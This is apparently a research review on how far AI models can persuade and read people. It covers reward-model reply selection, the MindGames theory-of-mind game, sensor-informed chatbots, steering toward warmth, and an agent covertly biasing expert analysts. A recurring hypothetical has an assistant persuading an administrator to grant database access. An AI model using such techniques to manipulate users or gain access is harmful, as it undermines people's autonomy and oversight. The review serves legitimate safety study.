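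When Hölbling and colleagues analysed five factors together, they found that models were more persuasive relative to humans in conversation than in single messages. The difference was large, about half a standard deviation, but they had only 12 data points and warn that the result may be a statistical accident. They also suggest that the rise in AI persuasiveness over time may come from the move to conversations rather than from better models.

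UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, was more persuasive than humans, even though the humans were better at asking questions to learn about the other person. GPT-4 wrote four times as many sentences as the humans, agreed with people more often, and gave practical help, such as the names of vegan brands.

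Earlier research had concluded that models were no more persuasive than standard political campaigning. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models from four companies on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Advertisements are easier to outperform than a human debater because they can't respond to the listener, but they are what a campaign manager would compare a chatbot with.

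### What makes one model more persuasive than another

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger set of experiments, which tested what raises persuasion most: a bigger model, further training, a better prompt or information about the target. In these experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. There were no human persuaders.

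Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training was associated with an extra 1.59 pp of persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's later training differed by 3.5 pp, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Among the commercial models, which each company had trained in its own way, size had no reliable effect.

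The researchers also trained models to persuade. Training them on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment made them almost no more persuasive. Adding a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's output, worked better. The researchers trained it on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a given reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn the first model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 pp to the 7.3 pp effect that the freely available models had without it. It made a small Llama model, the kind that can run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Such training raised persuasion by up to 51%. With the companies' own models, the same method added less than 1 pp, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar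 to leave much choice.

The researchers gave each model one of eight prompts, and the choice of prompt also affected how persuasive it was. The most effective prompt, an instruction to provide facts and evidence, produced an effect of 10.6 pp, 27% more than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts to use two techniques that rely on attention to the other person, moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (asking open questions and listening without judging), were less effective than the plain instruction.

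Giving models information about the person they were trying to persuade raised persuasion by only 0.43 percentage points. Some models received the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it. Others were trained on data that also covered age, gender and politics, or used such data to help choose their replies. None of these methods added more than 1 percentage point.

The most persuasive conditions again all relied on factual claims. The number of claims explained 44% of the differences in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among the commercial models. More persuasive conditions also tended to be less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate under the other prompts, compared with 62% under the facts-and-evidence prompt. But falsehood doesn't seem to have helped. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it was no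 more persuasive than when they asked it for information. It seems more likely that accuracy fell because a model that has to produce many claims starts to run out of true ones.

The claim-density account explains the reward model's effect less well. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At the average rate Hackenburg and colleagues found across prompts, 0.3 pp per claim, that would explain about 0.35 pp of a 2.3 pp gain. The first few extra claims may have a larger effect than later ones, so claim density might still explain the rest. But the reward model used the conversation so far to select the reply most likely to work next, which is at least a crude form of adapting to the other person.

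### Does this make social skill unimportant?

Social skill probably doesn't matter much in a 15-minute text conversation about public policy. In the 2026 contest, human persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied on facts, and they were 6.0 pp less persuasive than the AI's. This fits Moore and colleagues' finding that o3 could persuade people without planning theory of mind.

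Those persuaders chose their own approach, though, so a debater may have turned to listening because the facts weren't working. It is also hard to know how well any of them listened. The experiments on prompts avoid the first problem because the researchers assigned the approach at random, but a model that does badly when told to use deep canvassing may just be bad at deep canvassing. In the first three experiments of the contest, the researchers instructed every model to rely on information, so these results can't show what a model could do by reading people well.

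The human persuaders also differed very little from each other. Within a group, their true effects typically varied by less than 1 percentage point around the group's average. This is more likely because the test gave skilled talkers very little opportunity to stand out than because 132 ordinary people were all about equally good at handling others.

The link between the number of claims and persuasion is a correlation across 13 group averages. With so few groups, anything else that accompanies a high number of claims, such as quick replies or a confident manner, could produce much of the same pattern. The slowed models are stronger evidence because the researchers changed the models' speed and message length, and persuasion fell. But the number of claims fell only as a consequence of those changes. Ratings of feeling understood also fell by 6.8 points with the slowed models, and enjoyment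 of the conversation fell by 6.4. Participants' ratings of the arguments and of how much they had learned fell more, by about 11.8 points each, which favours the claim-density account. Still, a 55-word message has less room both for facts and for acknowledging what the other person said.

Giving a model a profile of its target is also a poor test of whether adapting to the person matters, because every model in the 2025 experiments could read and respond to what its partner wrote, with or without a profile. A profile adds little if the person has just explained their objection. Conversation was more persuasive than a single 200-word message, by 2.9 percentage points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5. But a conversation also contains far more text, so we can't tell how much of that advantage came from the back-and-forth.

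The contest also left out several situations in which social skill should matter more. The partners were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that their results may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. The conversations were in text, without the voice and facial expressions that canvassers rely on heavily. Participants could not paste in prepared text, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply, so they were much slower than a scam-compound worker who pastes from a script all day would be. The stakes were also low, since hardly anyone loses their job over an opinion about transport policy given in a survey, as Dana could over the database.

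### People whom facts do not move

Facts can persuade even people who are often assumed to ignore evidence, such as believers in conspiracy theories. Linch recalls a 2024 experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%. In the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training moved people by 15.9 percentage points on average and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points, though opponents have more room to move on the scale. Most of the change in the contest had faded five to ten months later, but the change doesn't need to last if a threat only requires someone to agree once.

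Facts about an issue are less useful for getting people to act than for changing their opinions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked people to sign real petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, using their own names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. The strategy that relied on facts about the issue was one of the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. The best strategy for getting signatures let the model combine all the others and choose among them during the conversation, and it raised signing by 23.7 points.

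This is modest evidence that flexibility helps. All eight strategies worked, and the best one, getting people to plan when and how they would act, came within 2.5 points of the combination. More importantly for the threat models, the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, whereas the changes of opinion came mainly from people who didn't. The models were good at getting sympathisers to take a low-effort action, but the study did not test whether they could get opponents to take a demanding one.

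Claims do little to persuade someone who already knows the facts, and Dana knows more about her database than the assistant does. They also don't persuade someone who objects out of concern about blame, unless a claim offers protection from it. In these cases, a persuader has to find out what the person wants and change the offer, as the assistant did with its one-day trial.

People who check claims are even harder to persuade. In the most persuasive set-up of the 2025 experiments, a conversation contained about 22 claims, of which 30%, or nearly seven, were inaccurate. Survey participants have little reason to look for these errors and rarely notice them. But Omar, whose job is to ask who let a machine write to the customer database, would need to catch only one to stop believing the rest, so a long list of claims could easily persuade him less than a short one.

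## Can models read the person they are talking to, and how fast is this improving?

Language models use information about a person well once they have it, but often fail to get it. The clearest evidence comes from MindGames, a persuasion game in which players who just list many facts usually lose. Moore, Cooper and colleagues introduced the game in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) and used it to compare people with o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024. In 2026 they reported results for o3, a later OpenAI model, and replaced the game's automated target with real people.

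### How MindGames works

A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, such as three AI policies. Each proposal may raise, lower or leave unchanged each of three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them, which makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose a particular proposal. The target doesn't know four of the facts and has its own preferences. The persuader can withhold facts but can't invent them, and can send at most eight messages.

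The original target is a simple program that scores each proposal by the effects it has information about. It counts preferred effects as gains and unwanted ones as losses, then chooses the proposal with the highest total. It answers questions truthfully, never volunteers information and accepts every fact it is given. Flattery and urgency don't affect its choice because only facts enter the total.

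At the start of every game, the target prefers a proposal that the persuader doesn't want. If the target learned every fact, it would switch to another proposal the persuader doesn't want. It chooses the persuader's proposal only if it learns two particular facts without learning too many of the others. The persuader can see what the target knows and values in the revealed condition, but has to find out by asking in the hidden condition.

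A smaller version with two attributes shows why asking matters. Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, and the true effects are these:

| Proposal | Effect on safety | Effect on public trust |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0 |
| B | +1 | +1 |
| C | +1 | −1 |

Ruth, an invented target who reasons exactly as the program does, is choosing between options A, B and C. She values safety and trust at +1 each, but doesn't know how A affects safety, how C affects trust, or how B affects either. She counts unknown effects as 0, so she scores A and B at 0 and C at 1, and prefers C. With full information, she would score A at 1, B at 2 and C at 0, and choose B. But if she learns only that A raises safety and that C lowers trust, she scores A at 1 and the other two at 0, and chooses A.

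A persuader who knew all this would need only one short message. Without that knowledge, the persuader couldn't rule out that the listener was Joel. Joel also likes safety, but he values trust at −1 because he thinks people already trust these systems too much. He knows that B raises safety, but not how A affects safety, how B affects trust, or how C affects either. He starts out preferring B and would switch to A if he learned that A raises safety and that B raises trust.

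| What the persuader reveals | Ruth's totals for A, B, C | Ruth's choice | Joel's totals for A, B, C | Joel's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 0, 1 | C | 0, 1, 0 | B |
| A's safety and C's trust | 1, 0, 0 | **A** | 1, 1, 1 | B |
| A's safety and B's trust | 1, 1, 1 | C | 1, 0, 0 | **A** |
| A's safety, B's trust and C's trust | 1, 1, 0 | A and B tie | 1, 0, 1 | A and C tie |
| Everything | 1, 2, 0 | B | 1, 0, 2 | C |

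When every proposal ties, the program keeps its first choice, so the message that persuades Ruth does not change Joel's choice, and vice versa. Sending both messages leaves A tied with a rival for either target. The persuader therefore has to learn what the target wants and already knows before saying anything about the proposals.

Guessing works even less well in the full game. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two ruin the attempt and five make no difference. If a persuader reveals a fact at random n times, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is

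P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of drawing neither of the two ruinous facts. The part in brackets is the chance of drawing both necessary facts, given that every draw is one of the seven safe facts. With six draws, the product is 0.221 × 0.340, or about 7.5%, the highest chance for any number of draws. With fewer draws, the persuader is more likely to miss a necessary fact, and with more, it is more likely to reveal a ruinous one.

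### Playing against the program

In 2025, o1-preview won 78% of its games in the revealed condition, while people won 22%. In the hidden condition, people won 29% and o1-preview won 18%, which was not reliably better than chance, generously set at 10%. DeepSeek-R1, another model that reasons at length before it answers, did nearly as well as o1-preview in the revealed condition. That condition is not trivially easy, since GPT-4o and two Llama models won at most 20% of their games in it.

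The transcripts show how o1-preview lost. Its first message revealed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people. People won no games with their first message, about 20% by the third and 29% by the eighth. The models' success rate did not rise with the number of messages they sent, so they seem to have gained almost nothing from the conversation. In about 40% of games, people asked about everything the target knew and wanted, but no model did so in more than 23%.

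In the first of the 2026 experiments, Moore and colleagues had o3 play 200 games in each condition and compared its results with the earlier human ones. o3 won 65% in the revealed condition and 6% in the hidden one. A persuader that revealed six random facts would have done slightly better than 6%.

In the hidden condition, where players could not see the target's mental state, o3 asked 4.7 questions per game, not many fewer than the 6.1 that people asked. But it also disclosed 5.3 facts per game, against 2.5 for people, as if it had decided what to say before hearing the answers. When Moore and colleagues showed players the target's mental state, o3's behaviour changed only a little, to 3.3 questions and 4.0 facts, while people cut their questions almost in half.

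Moore and colleagues interpret this as a difference in kind, with people using a causal model of the target and o3 relying on associations between cues and replies. They concede that the scores alone can't prove this. o3 may instead have lost track of who knew what, planned badly over several steps, or coped poorly with a partner that answers only the exact question and otherwise sends canned replies. The human benchmark was also low. Some people won every game and others won none, and being shown the target's mental state did not help people, which suggests many of them had trouble with the rules.

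### Playing against people

The other two experiments used human targets. In the second, the researchers assigned targets likes and dislikes and paid them a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit them. In the third, targets kept their own opinions, which the researchers had estimated with a survey.

| Target | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, revealed | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
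| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| Person playing a role | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own opinions | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

With human targets, o3 beat human persuaders in every comparison, but only its leads in the revealed condition were statistically significant. The samples were small. The 94% figure comes from 17 wins in 18 games. In the role-play experiment, Moore and colleagues kept only 184 of 413 games. They excluded most of the others because the target's first choice didn't fit the assigned values.

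o3 did not win by becoming more curious. In the hidden condition of the role-play experiment, it asked 0.4 questions per game, so in most games it asked nothing, and it still won half of them. Moore and colleagues then worked out what the program would have chosen after reading the same conversations. It would have picked o3's proposal 2% of the time, and the human persuaders' proposal 2% of the time as well. Almost everything that worked on people, whoever was doing the persuading, would have failed against the program.

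One reason is that people volunteer information. A target might ask which option does most for the environment, and the persuader then knows what she cares about. Another is that people who find two proposals equally good may choose the one the other player wants, as a favour.

o3 also doesn't seem to have won the role-play games by fooling anyone. Across both kinds of persuader, the human targets made the same choice as the program would have in 61% of games, an equally good one in 20% and a better one in 19%. They never made a worse one. So these games are evidence of influence without much theory of mind, but poor evidence of manipulation.

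The third experiment left more room for rhetoric because targets could change their minds about what they valued. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems, which changes what "safe" means rather than adding a fact about a proposal. But o3 mostly supplied facts, at 5.1 per game compared with 2.6 for people in the hidden condition. This is roughly what we would expect from the high claim density of other persuasive models.

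Moore and colleagues suggest dividing the task into two steps, eliciting what the target thinks and then working out which facts would change the target's choice. o3 is very good at the second step but bad at the first. A talkative target volunteers what they think, which makes the hidden condition close to the revealed one for o3. People gain less from a talkative target because they are weaker at the second step.

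That can't be the whole explanation, because the program would also have been convinced if the persuaders had used the volunteered information well. But it does suggest that the weakness protects people who don't volunteer their reasons. Dana said nothing about the database for two days, and a model that waited for her to explain would have waited longer. She is still much easier to read than the program, because one friendly question got her to tell the story about the contractor. The volunteers in the experiments were easier still, because they had been told to listen to the other player and nobody was going to blame them for a bad choice about AI policy.

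### Newer models

o3 came out in April 2025, which makes it an old model, and no later one seems to have a published MindGames score. The nearest test of later models is the task in which Slater and colleagues had models stage false beliefs, and there progress was steep. Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, managed one of the 440 items, while GPT-5, from August 2025, managed most of them. The comparison flatters the trend somewhat, as Haiku was a small model even in its day.

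GPT-5 was also the only model to beat the 40 human participants, who used a drag-and-drop version of the task and had first passed two easy items. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to the human result, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 did worse. GPT-5's success varied more than people's when the same problem was set in a hotel, a hospital or a military base. Slater and colleagues take this as a hint that the models may rely more on word associations than on a single general ability.

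However, the model in this task arranges the scene itself, so it always has the information about which character saw what and never has to elicit it. The task is therefore closer to the revealed condition of MindGames, where o3 already did well, and we can infer little from GPT-5's score about whether newer models have become better at eliciting information.

*SocialGym* (2026), a set of social games for language models, shows a more basic failure to keep track of what a listener knows. In the game Chameleon, all players but one know a secret word. That player tries to blend in and guess it, so the others must talk about the word without saying it. GPT-5-mini players said the word in 68% of games and GPT-4o players in 96%, even counting only games in which no earlier clue had given it away. GPT-5-mini is a small model and GPT-4o is an old one, and the failure isn't universal. In a similar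 game about a secret location, only six models, including the small GPT-4o-mini and Gemma3-4B, gave the location away in 19% or more of their games.

An assistant with this problem would be a liability in the thread with Dana and Omar, because it might correctly identify that Dana worries about looking careless and still mention it in front of Omar.

### Guessing from a transcript

*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) brings together two years of research by the AI Security Institute (AISI), including a guessing game based on 5,060 conversations. The guesser reads the transcript of a conversation and makes a guess about the person in it. AISI compared 35 models, released between mid-2024 and late 2026, with human guessers.

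| Guesser | Share right | Correct guesses per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 53% | 530 |
| Best frontier model | about 57% | about 570 |
| Best fine-tuned open-weight model | 74% | 740 |

In a game with two equally likely answers, random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Humans are right about 53% of the time. The best frontier model is right about 57% of the time, so a persuader who relied on it would still misread about 43% of people. Because this model is the top scorer among 35, a little of its lead over humans is probably luck.

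The frontier models span more than two years, during which other abilities improved greatly. If the best of them reached only 57%, progress at this task can't have been fast, unless the early models scored far below the 50% expected from guessing.

After fine-tuning (further training on a particular task), the open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, got 170 more guesses right per 1,000 than the best frontier model. The transcripts therefore contained clues that both people and the frontier models missed. But the skill may be narrower than it looks, because a fine-tuned model can learn how people write when they play this particular game, and that might be of little use with a database administrator.

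The guessers also had only a transcript and could not ask questions, which is the step at which o3 did so badly. AISI's work on predicting people's goals and intentions covers information that is more useful to a persuader. Dana's intention to keep refusing, and her reason for it, mattered more to the assistant than almost any other fact about her. But predicting her intentions well is not enough if the model first has to get her talking.

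When models do ask the questions, they can be very effective. Gausen describes social deduction games, played by 16,000 people, in which AI systems were "superhuman" at extracting secret information. Players had an incentive to keep their secrets if they thought their partner was an AI.

This need not contradict MindGames, because the two tasks require different things. In the deduction games, the goal is to get the secret, so the model has an obvious reason to ask for it. In MindGames, information about the target is only a means, and the model has to realise that it needs to ask before it argues. Models may be good at questioning people and still fail to see when they need to do it. The incentive in Gausen's games also rewards passing for human, and an AI that does this will hear many secrets even if it doesn't understand anyone particularly well.

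### Reading the body

A model could learn about a person without asking questions if it had another source of information. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot data on people's heart rates and pupils while it argued with them. The chatbot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, an old model. The 24 participants wore a virtual reality headset with built-in sensors, and each held four spoken conversations on subjects such as education and the cost of living. The chatbot always took the opposite side, in replies of at most two sentences, so it could not win by listing many facts.

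In two of the four conversations, the chatbot received the signals after each turn, along with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning this. Participants did not know the chatbot had this information during the first half of the session, when they rated its persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the signals and 2.33 without them. Over the whole session, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without them.

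Once the participants knew about the sensing, the difference in ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. There was no clear sign that their opinions became harder to change. Since everyone learned about the sensing at the same point, the drop might also come from tiredness or having heard the chatbot twice already. One participant knew that the chatbot was using the signals but couldn't tell how.

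These effects are large for a study of 24 people, and a larger study might well find smaller ones. Wei and colleagues stress that they did not show that the chatbot read emotions accurately. Their comparison removed both the signals and the instruction to infer the person's state, so the instruction may explain much of the effect. A good way to test this would be to give a chatbot the same instruction but random numbers in place of a heart rate.

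The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the signals. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% when it didn't have them. It may simply have sounded more confident, which some people find persuasive. If sensors do replace questions, a model's weakness at asking them will matter less wherever people wear watches and headsets. But the assistant could learn from a raised pulse only that Dana was upset, not that the reason was last year's contractor.

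### How long the weakness may last

The main reason to expect this weakness to disappear is that models already do much better with a little help. In 2025, Moore and colleagues tested several changes to the hidden condition of MindGames, with 20 games for each change. Hinting that the persuader might want to ask questions did not improve results. But o1-preview won 60% of its games after seeing the record of one well-played game, up from about 20%. When it had to choose at every turn between asking and disclosing, it won 80%, about as often as when it was shown the target's mental state.

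With only 20 games, a model that wins 16 might have a true success rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Even 58% is far above o1-preview's unaided result and twice the rate people achieved. The improvement came from changing the format of the model's replies, without retraining, and any operator could make such a change. A capable model might even impose such a format on itself if it recognised that it tends to talk too soon.

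With the same changes, GPT-4o and the Llama models asked more questions, in some versions in every game, but won no more often. They couldn't use the answers, which fits their poor scores in the revealed condition. So prompting a model to ask questions helps only if it can already use the answers. o3 could, and later models very probably can too.

In the other studies, models also had the information they needed but did little with it by default. After fine-tuning, an open-weight model did much better than the best frontier model in AISI's guessing game. In a preliminary test by Wei and colleagues, judges assessed whether a chatbot's replies adapted to emotion. They found that the replies did so in 3% of cases when the chatbot had only the bodily signals, and in nearly all cases when it was also told to use them.

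The way companies train models may be part of the cause. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 may have learned to associate long, informative answers with reward. Most users who ask a chatbot something want an answer rather than more questions. A company that wanted a model that negotiates or sells well would reward different behaviour, and it would have commercial reasons to do so.

However, training works best where success can be scored quickly and easily. A computer can check a proof or run a program's tests in seconds, and can do so millions of times. Finding out whether a person has come to trust a model requires letting the model talk to them and then waiting. Gausen ranks trials with human participants as the most demanding way to evaluate influence, and using them to train a model to influence people would be at least as demanding.

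Simulated people would give models a quick way to practise, but what the models learn may not transfer to real people. The games in *SocialGym* have outcomes that software can verify, such as votes, bribes and trades, so a model could play them repeatedly without human participants. But MindGames shows that a simulated target can be a poor substitute for a person. The approach that worked on people half the time would have worked on the program 2% of the time. A model that trained against the program would learn to be brief and precise, which may suit Omar but not a chatty volunteer. Simulated people built from language models might be more lifelike, but they would probably share the blind spots of the models that train on them.

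The cost of scoring conversations with real people is a weaker obstacle than it looks when the conversations are short. The reward model that made a small Llama model about as persuasive as GPT-4o was trained on about 56,000 such conversations. If each takes 15 minutes and participants earn £9 an hour, the rate Slater and colleagues used, that many conversations cost about £126,000 in wages. A university would struggle to pay that, but a leading AI company could easily afford it. Companies also get a lot of scoring for free, because a chatbot that sells insurance produces a record of who bought it and a companion app records who came back the next day.

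Slow feedback is harder to solve with money than high labor costs are. A company can run ten thousand month-long relationships at once, but it must wait a month to learn how they ended. Rare outcomes are even harder to learn from, since nobody can collect thousands of examples of an official quietly handing over access to a system. Models will therefore probably first get good at the parts of reading people that show results within one conversation, such as asking before arguing or noticing an objection behind a polite refusal. Skills that depend on months of shared history, or on several people who talk to each other, will probably take longer.

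The weakness seems more likely to be temporary than lasting, at least in one-to-one conversation, because it looks more like a matter of what models do by default than of what they are able to do. It may also disappear suddenly. Models did not improve in the hidden condition between o1-preview and o3, and they improved little in AISI's guessing game over two years, which would suggest slow progress for years to come. Yet one change of format or one round of fine-tuning raised scores by more than all of that progress, so default scores are an unreliable warning. Linch argues that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or hacking. If so, a model that reads people well could be in use for some time before any published test shows it, particularly if the company trained it to sell and never considered the safety implications.

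## Can models build trust over weeks?

People can grow attached to a chatbot within a month, but the strongest evidence that a model can steer someone's decisions comes from sessions of about an hour with experts who had no particular reason to be fond of it. People call both cases "trust", a word that often blurs three things. Liking a model means enjoying its company. Being attached to it means wanting to keep talking to it and minding when it is no longer available. Relying on its judgement means accepting its answer to a question one would otherwise have to think through.

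Any of the three can occur without the others. Dana might find the shipping company's assistant dull and not care if somebody replaced it, yet stop reading her server logs because its summaries have always been right. A widower might talk to a companion app every night but ask his daughter, rather than the app, about his pension.

Reliance gives a model the most influence over a person's decisions, because someone who relies on it needs no further persuading. Attachment mainly gives it influence over decisions about the model itself, such as whether to keep paying for it or switch it off. Some users, for example, have campaigned for the return of a retired model. Liking gives the least influence, because people who only enjoy a chatbot can easily leave it.

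### Four weeks of daily conversation

The best evidence on attachment comes from a trial by AISI and the University of Oxford, described in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025). The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults, a sample that matched the census, to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot ran on Llama-3.1-70B, an old open-weight model.

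The researchers did not set the chatbot's warmth with a prompt, which a participant might have talked it out of. They changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. First they trained a steering vector, a direction in those numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship. Then they added a multiple of it:

h′ = h + λv

Here h stands for the original activations, v for the steering vector and λ for the dose. At λ = +1 the chatbot joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and acted as if it cared about the user. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. The study randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. It also randomized whether participants discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot could see their earlier conversations.

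In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the lead had fallen by 62%, to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions dropped by 0.17 points per session, while those of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19. If both trends had continued at the same rate, the lead would have disappeared a little over two weeks later.

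By contrast, attachment increased, at least by the main measure, which was how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended. The warm versions raised this by 6.0 points. Sadness also grew by 1.9 points per week on average across all versions, and faster with the warm ones. But most of the growth came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Even as sadness grew, their sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points per week.

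A summary of Gausen's talk likens this pattern to addiction. Kirk and colleagues are more careful, suggesting that heavy use may crowd out better ways to spend time. They found that the warm versions had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, and this group was about four percentage points larger with the warm versions than with the cold ones. Some people will fall into the group by chance because it depends on two noisy trends, but chance should affect the warm and cold versions equally.

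Because people may not report their feelings accurately, the researchers also gave participants the option of saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end, which took extra time. After a month of daily use, 44% did so, compared with about 28% of people in a separate trial who had talked to it only once. Politeness alone would not explain the difference. But the researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random, and the coldest version of the chatbot also drew many goodbyes, so the test probably measures more than affection. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% for the other versions.

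The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's warmth did. The table gives average differences over the month, in points on the same scale.

| What participants reported | Warm versions compared with cold | Personal topics compared with policy |
|---|---|---|
| Liking: the chatbot is engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Liking: the chatbot is likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Attachment: feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
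| Attachment: wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Helpfulness | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |

Kirk and colleagues count reliance as a sign of attachment, but the two columns suggest that it behaves differently from the other signs. Participants who discussed personal matters relied on the chatbot more even though they found it less helpful, and the gap in reliance grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Part of the gap may come from the questionnaire, which asked whether people wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and whether they acted on its advice. Personal problems, such as a quarrel with a sister, give people more to act on than a debate about transport policy does.

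The chatbot got these results without reading people especially well. Everyone at a given setting got the same level of warmth. Attachment peaked at λ = 0.5 and was lower at the maximum. Access to earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed it. Even without that access, participants rated the warm versions 13 points more personalised than the cold ones, so it seems a model can make people feel known with little information about them.

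A company could therefore make users attached to a model without improving its interactive social skill, and may already be doing so unintentionally. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as their chatbot at λ = 0.28. Companies often train models on people's preferences in single conversations, where warmth appeals most.

### An hour with a coding agent

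Reliance can form much faster than attachment. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The analysts practised causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect. All of them had passed a test on the subject, and 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience, according to *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. But the task was about farming, which was new to them.

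A fictional farming cooperative wanted to know whether to expand or end an advisory service for its members. Its board would pay for the service if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%, but had not said what it meant by productivity. Each analyst therefore had to make four choices:

- whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare how farms changed over time or compare them directly, with statistical adjustments
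- whether to cover only the farms that had enrolled or all members
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to the bigger producers

A competent analyst could defend either option each time, but each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to change the answer.

For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The analysts did not know about the coin flips or the agent's instructions, which were to argue honestly and to give way if the data clearly favoured the other option.

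In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where 50% would have meant no influence. On average, an option's share of the choices rose by 72 percentage points, from about 14% when the agent favoured the alternative to about 86% when the agent favoured that option.

This is less alarming than it sounds. If both options are fine, accepting a colleague's suggestion saves time and does no harm, and many of the analysts probably had no view to give up. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, reports that in 39% of the decisions they neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. It is more revealing that analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. But the agent spoke first in 77% of all decisions, so the 60% figure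 probably rests on fewer than 50 decisions.

The analysts resisted the agent more on the final recommendation. The agent's lean on whether to expand or end the service moved their answers by 17 points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). Yet the four earlier coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of these recommendations, while always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61% of the time. Suppose the service raises yield per hectare by 5% and yield per unit of cost by 2%. An agent that gets the analyst to measure yield per hectare has nearly decided the recommendation without having to mention it. Herdağdelen and colleagues did not plan the coin-flip analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

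The analysts mostly remembered what they had decided but not where their reasons came from. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI does not reveal its full influence. If so, Kirk and colleagues' questionnaire may have missed much of the reliance in their trial.

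Knowing about the danger may not help much. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, cites research in which warnings about a biased AI did not make people any better at avoiding its effects. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that experience, education and distrust of AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence in Anthropic's trial. With only 50 participants, though, the researchers could have missed a small or moderate difference.

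The analysts also had good reason to rely on the agent. Another 11 analysts had chosen to work without AI, and 55% of their analyses had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. Their median time was also longer, at 90 minutes compared with 65. Because these 11 chose their own group, they may have differed from the rest in other ways. But if the agent does prevent that many mistakes, telling analysts to stop relying on it would be bad advice.

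This matters even when nobody has given the agent a hidden preference. KIberblick reports that, without an assigned side, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of test runs. Analysts at fifty firms who use such an agent might all reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

### From attachment to obedience

Even together, the two studies do not support the conclusion that a model could make people grow attached to it and then get them to do what it says. Kirk and colleagues did not test whether attached participants would give anything up at the chatbot's request, and the analysts in the other study lost nothing by picking one good method over another.

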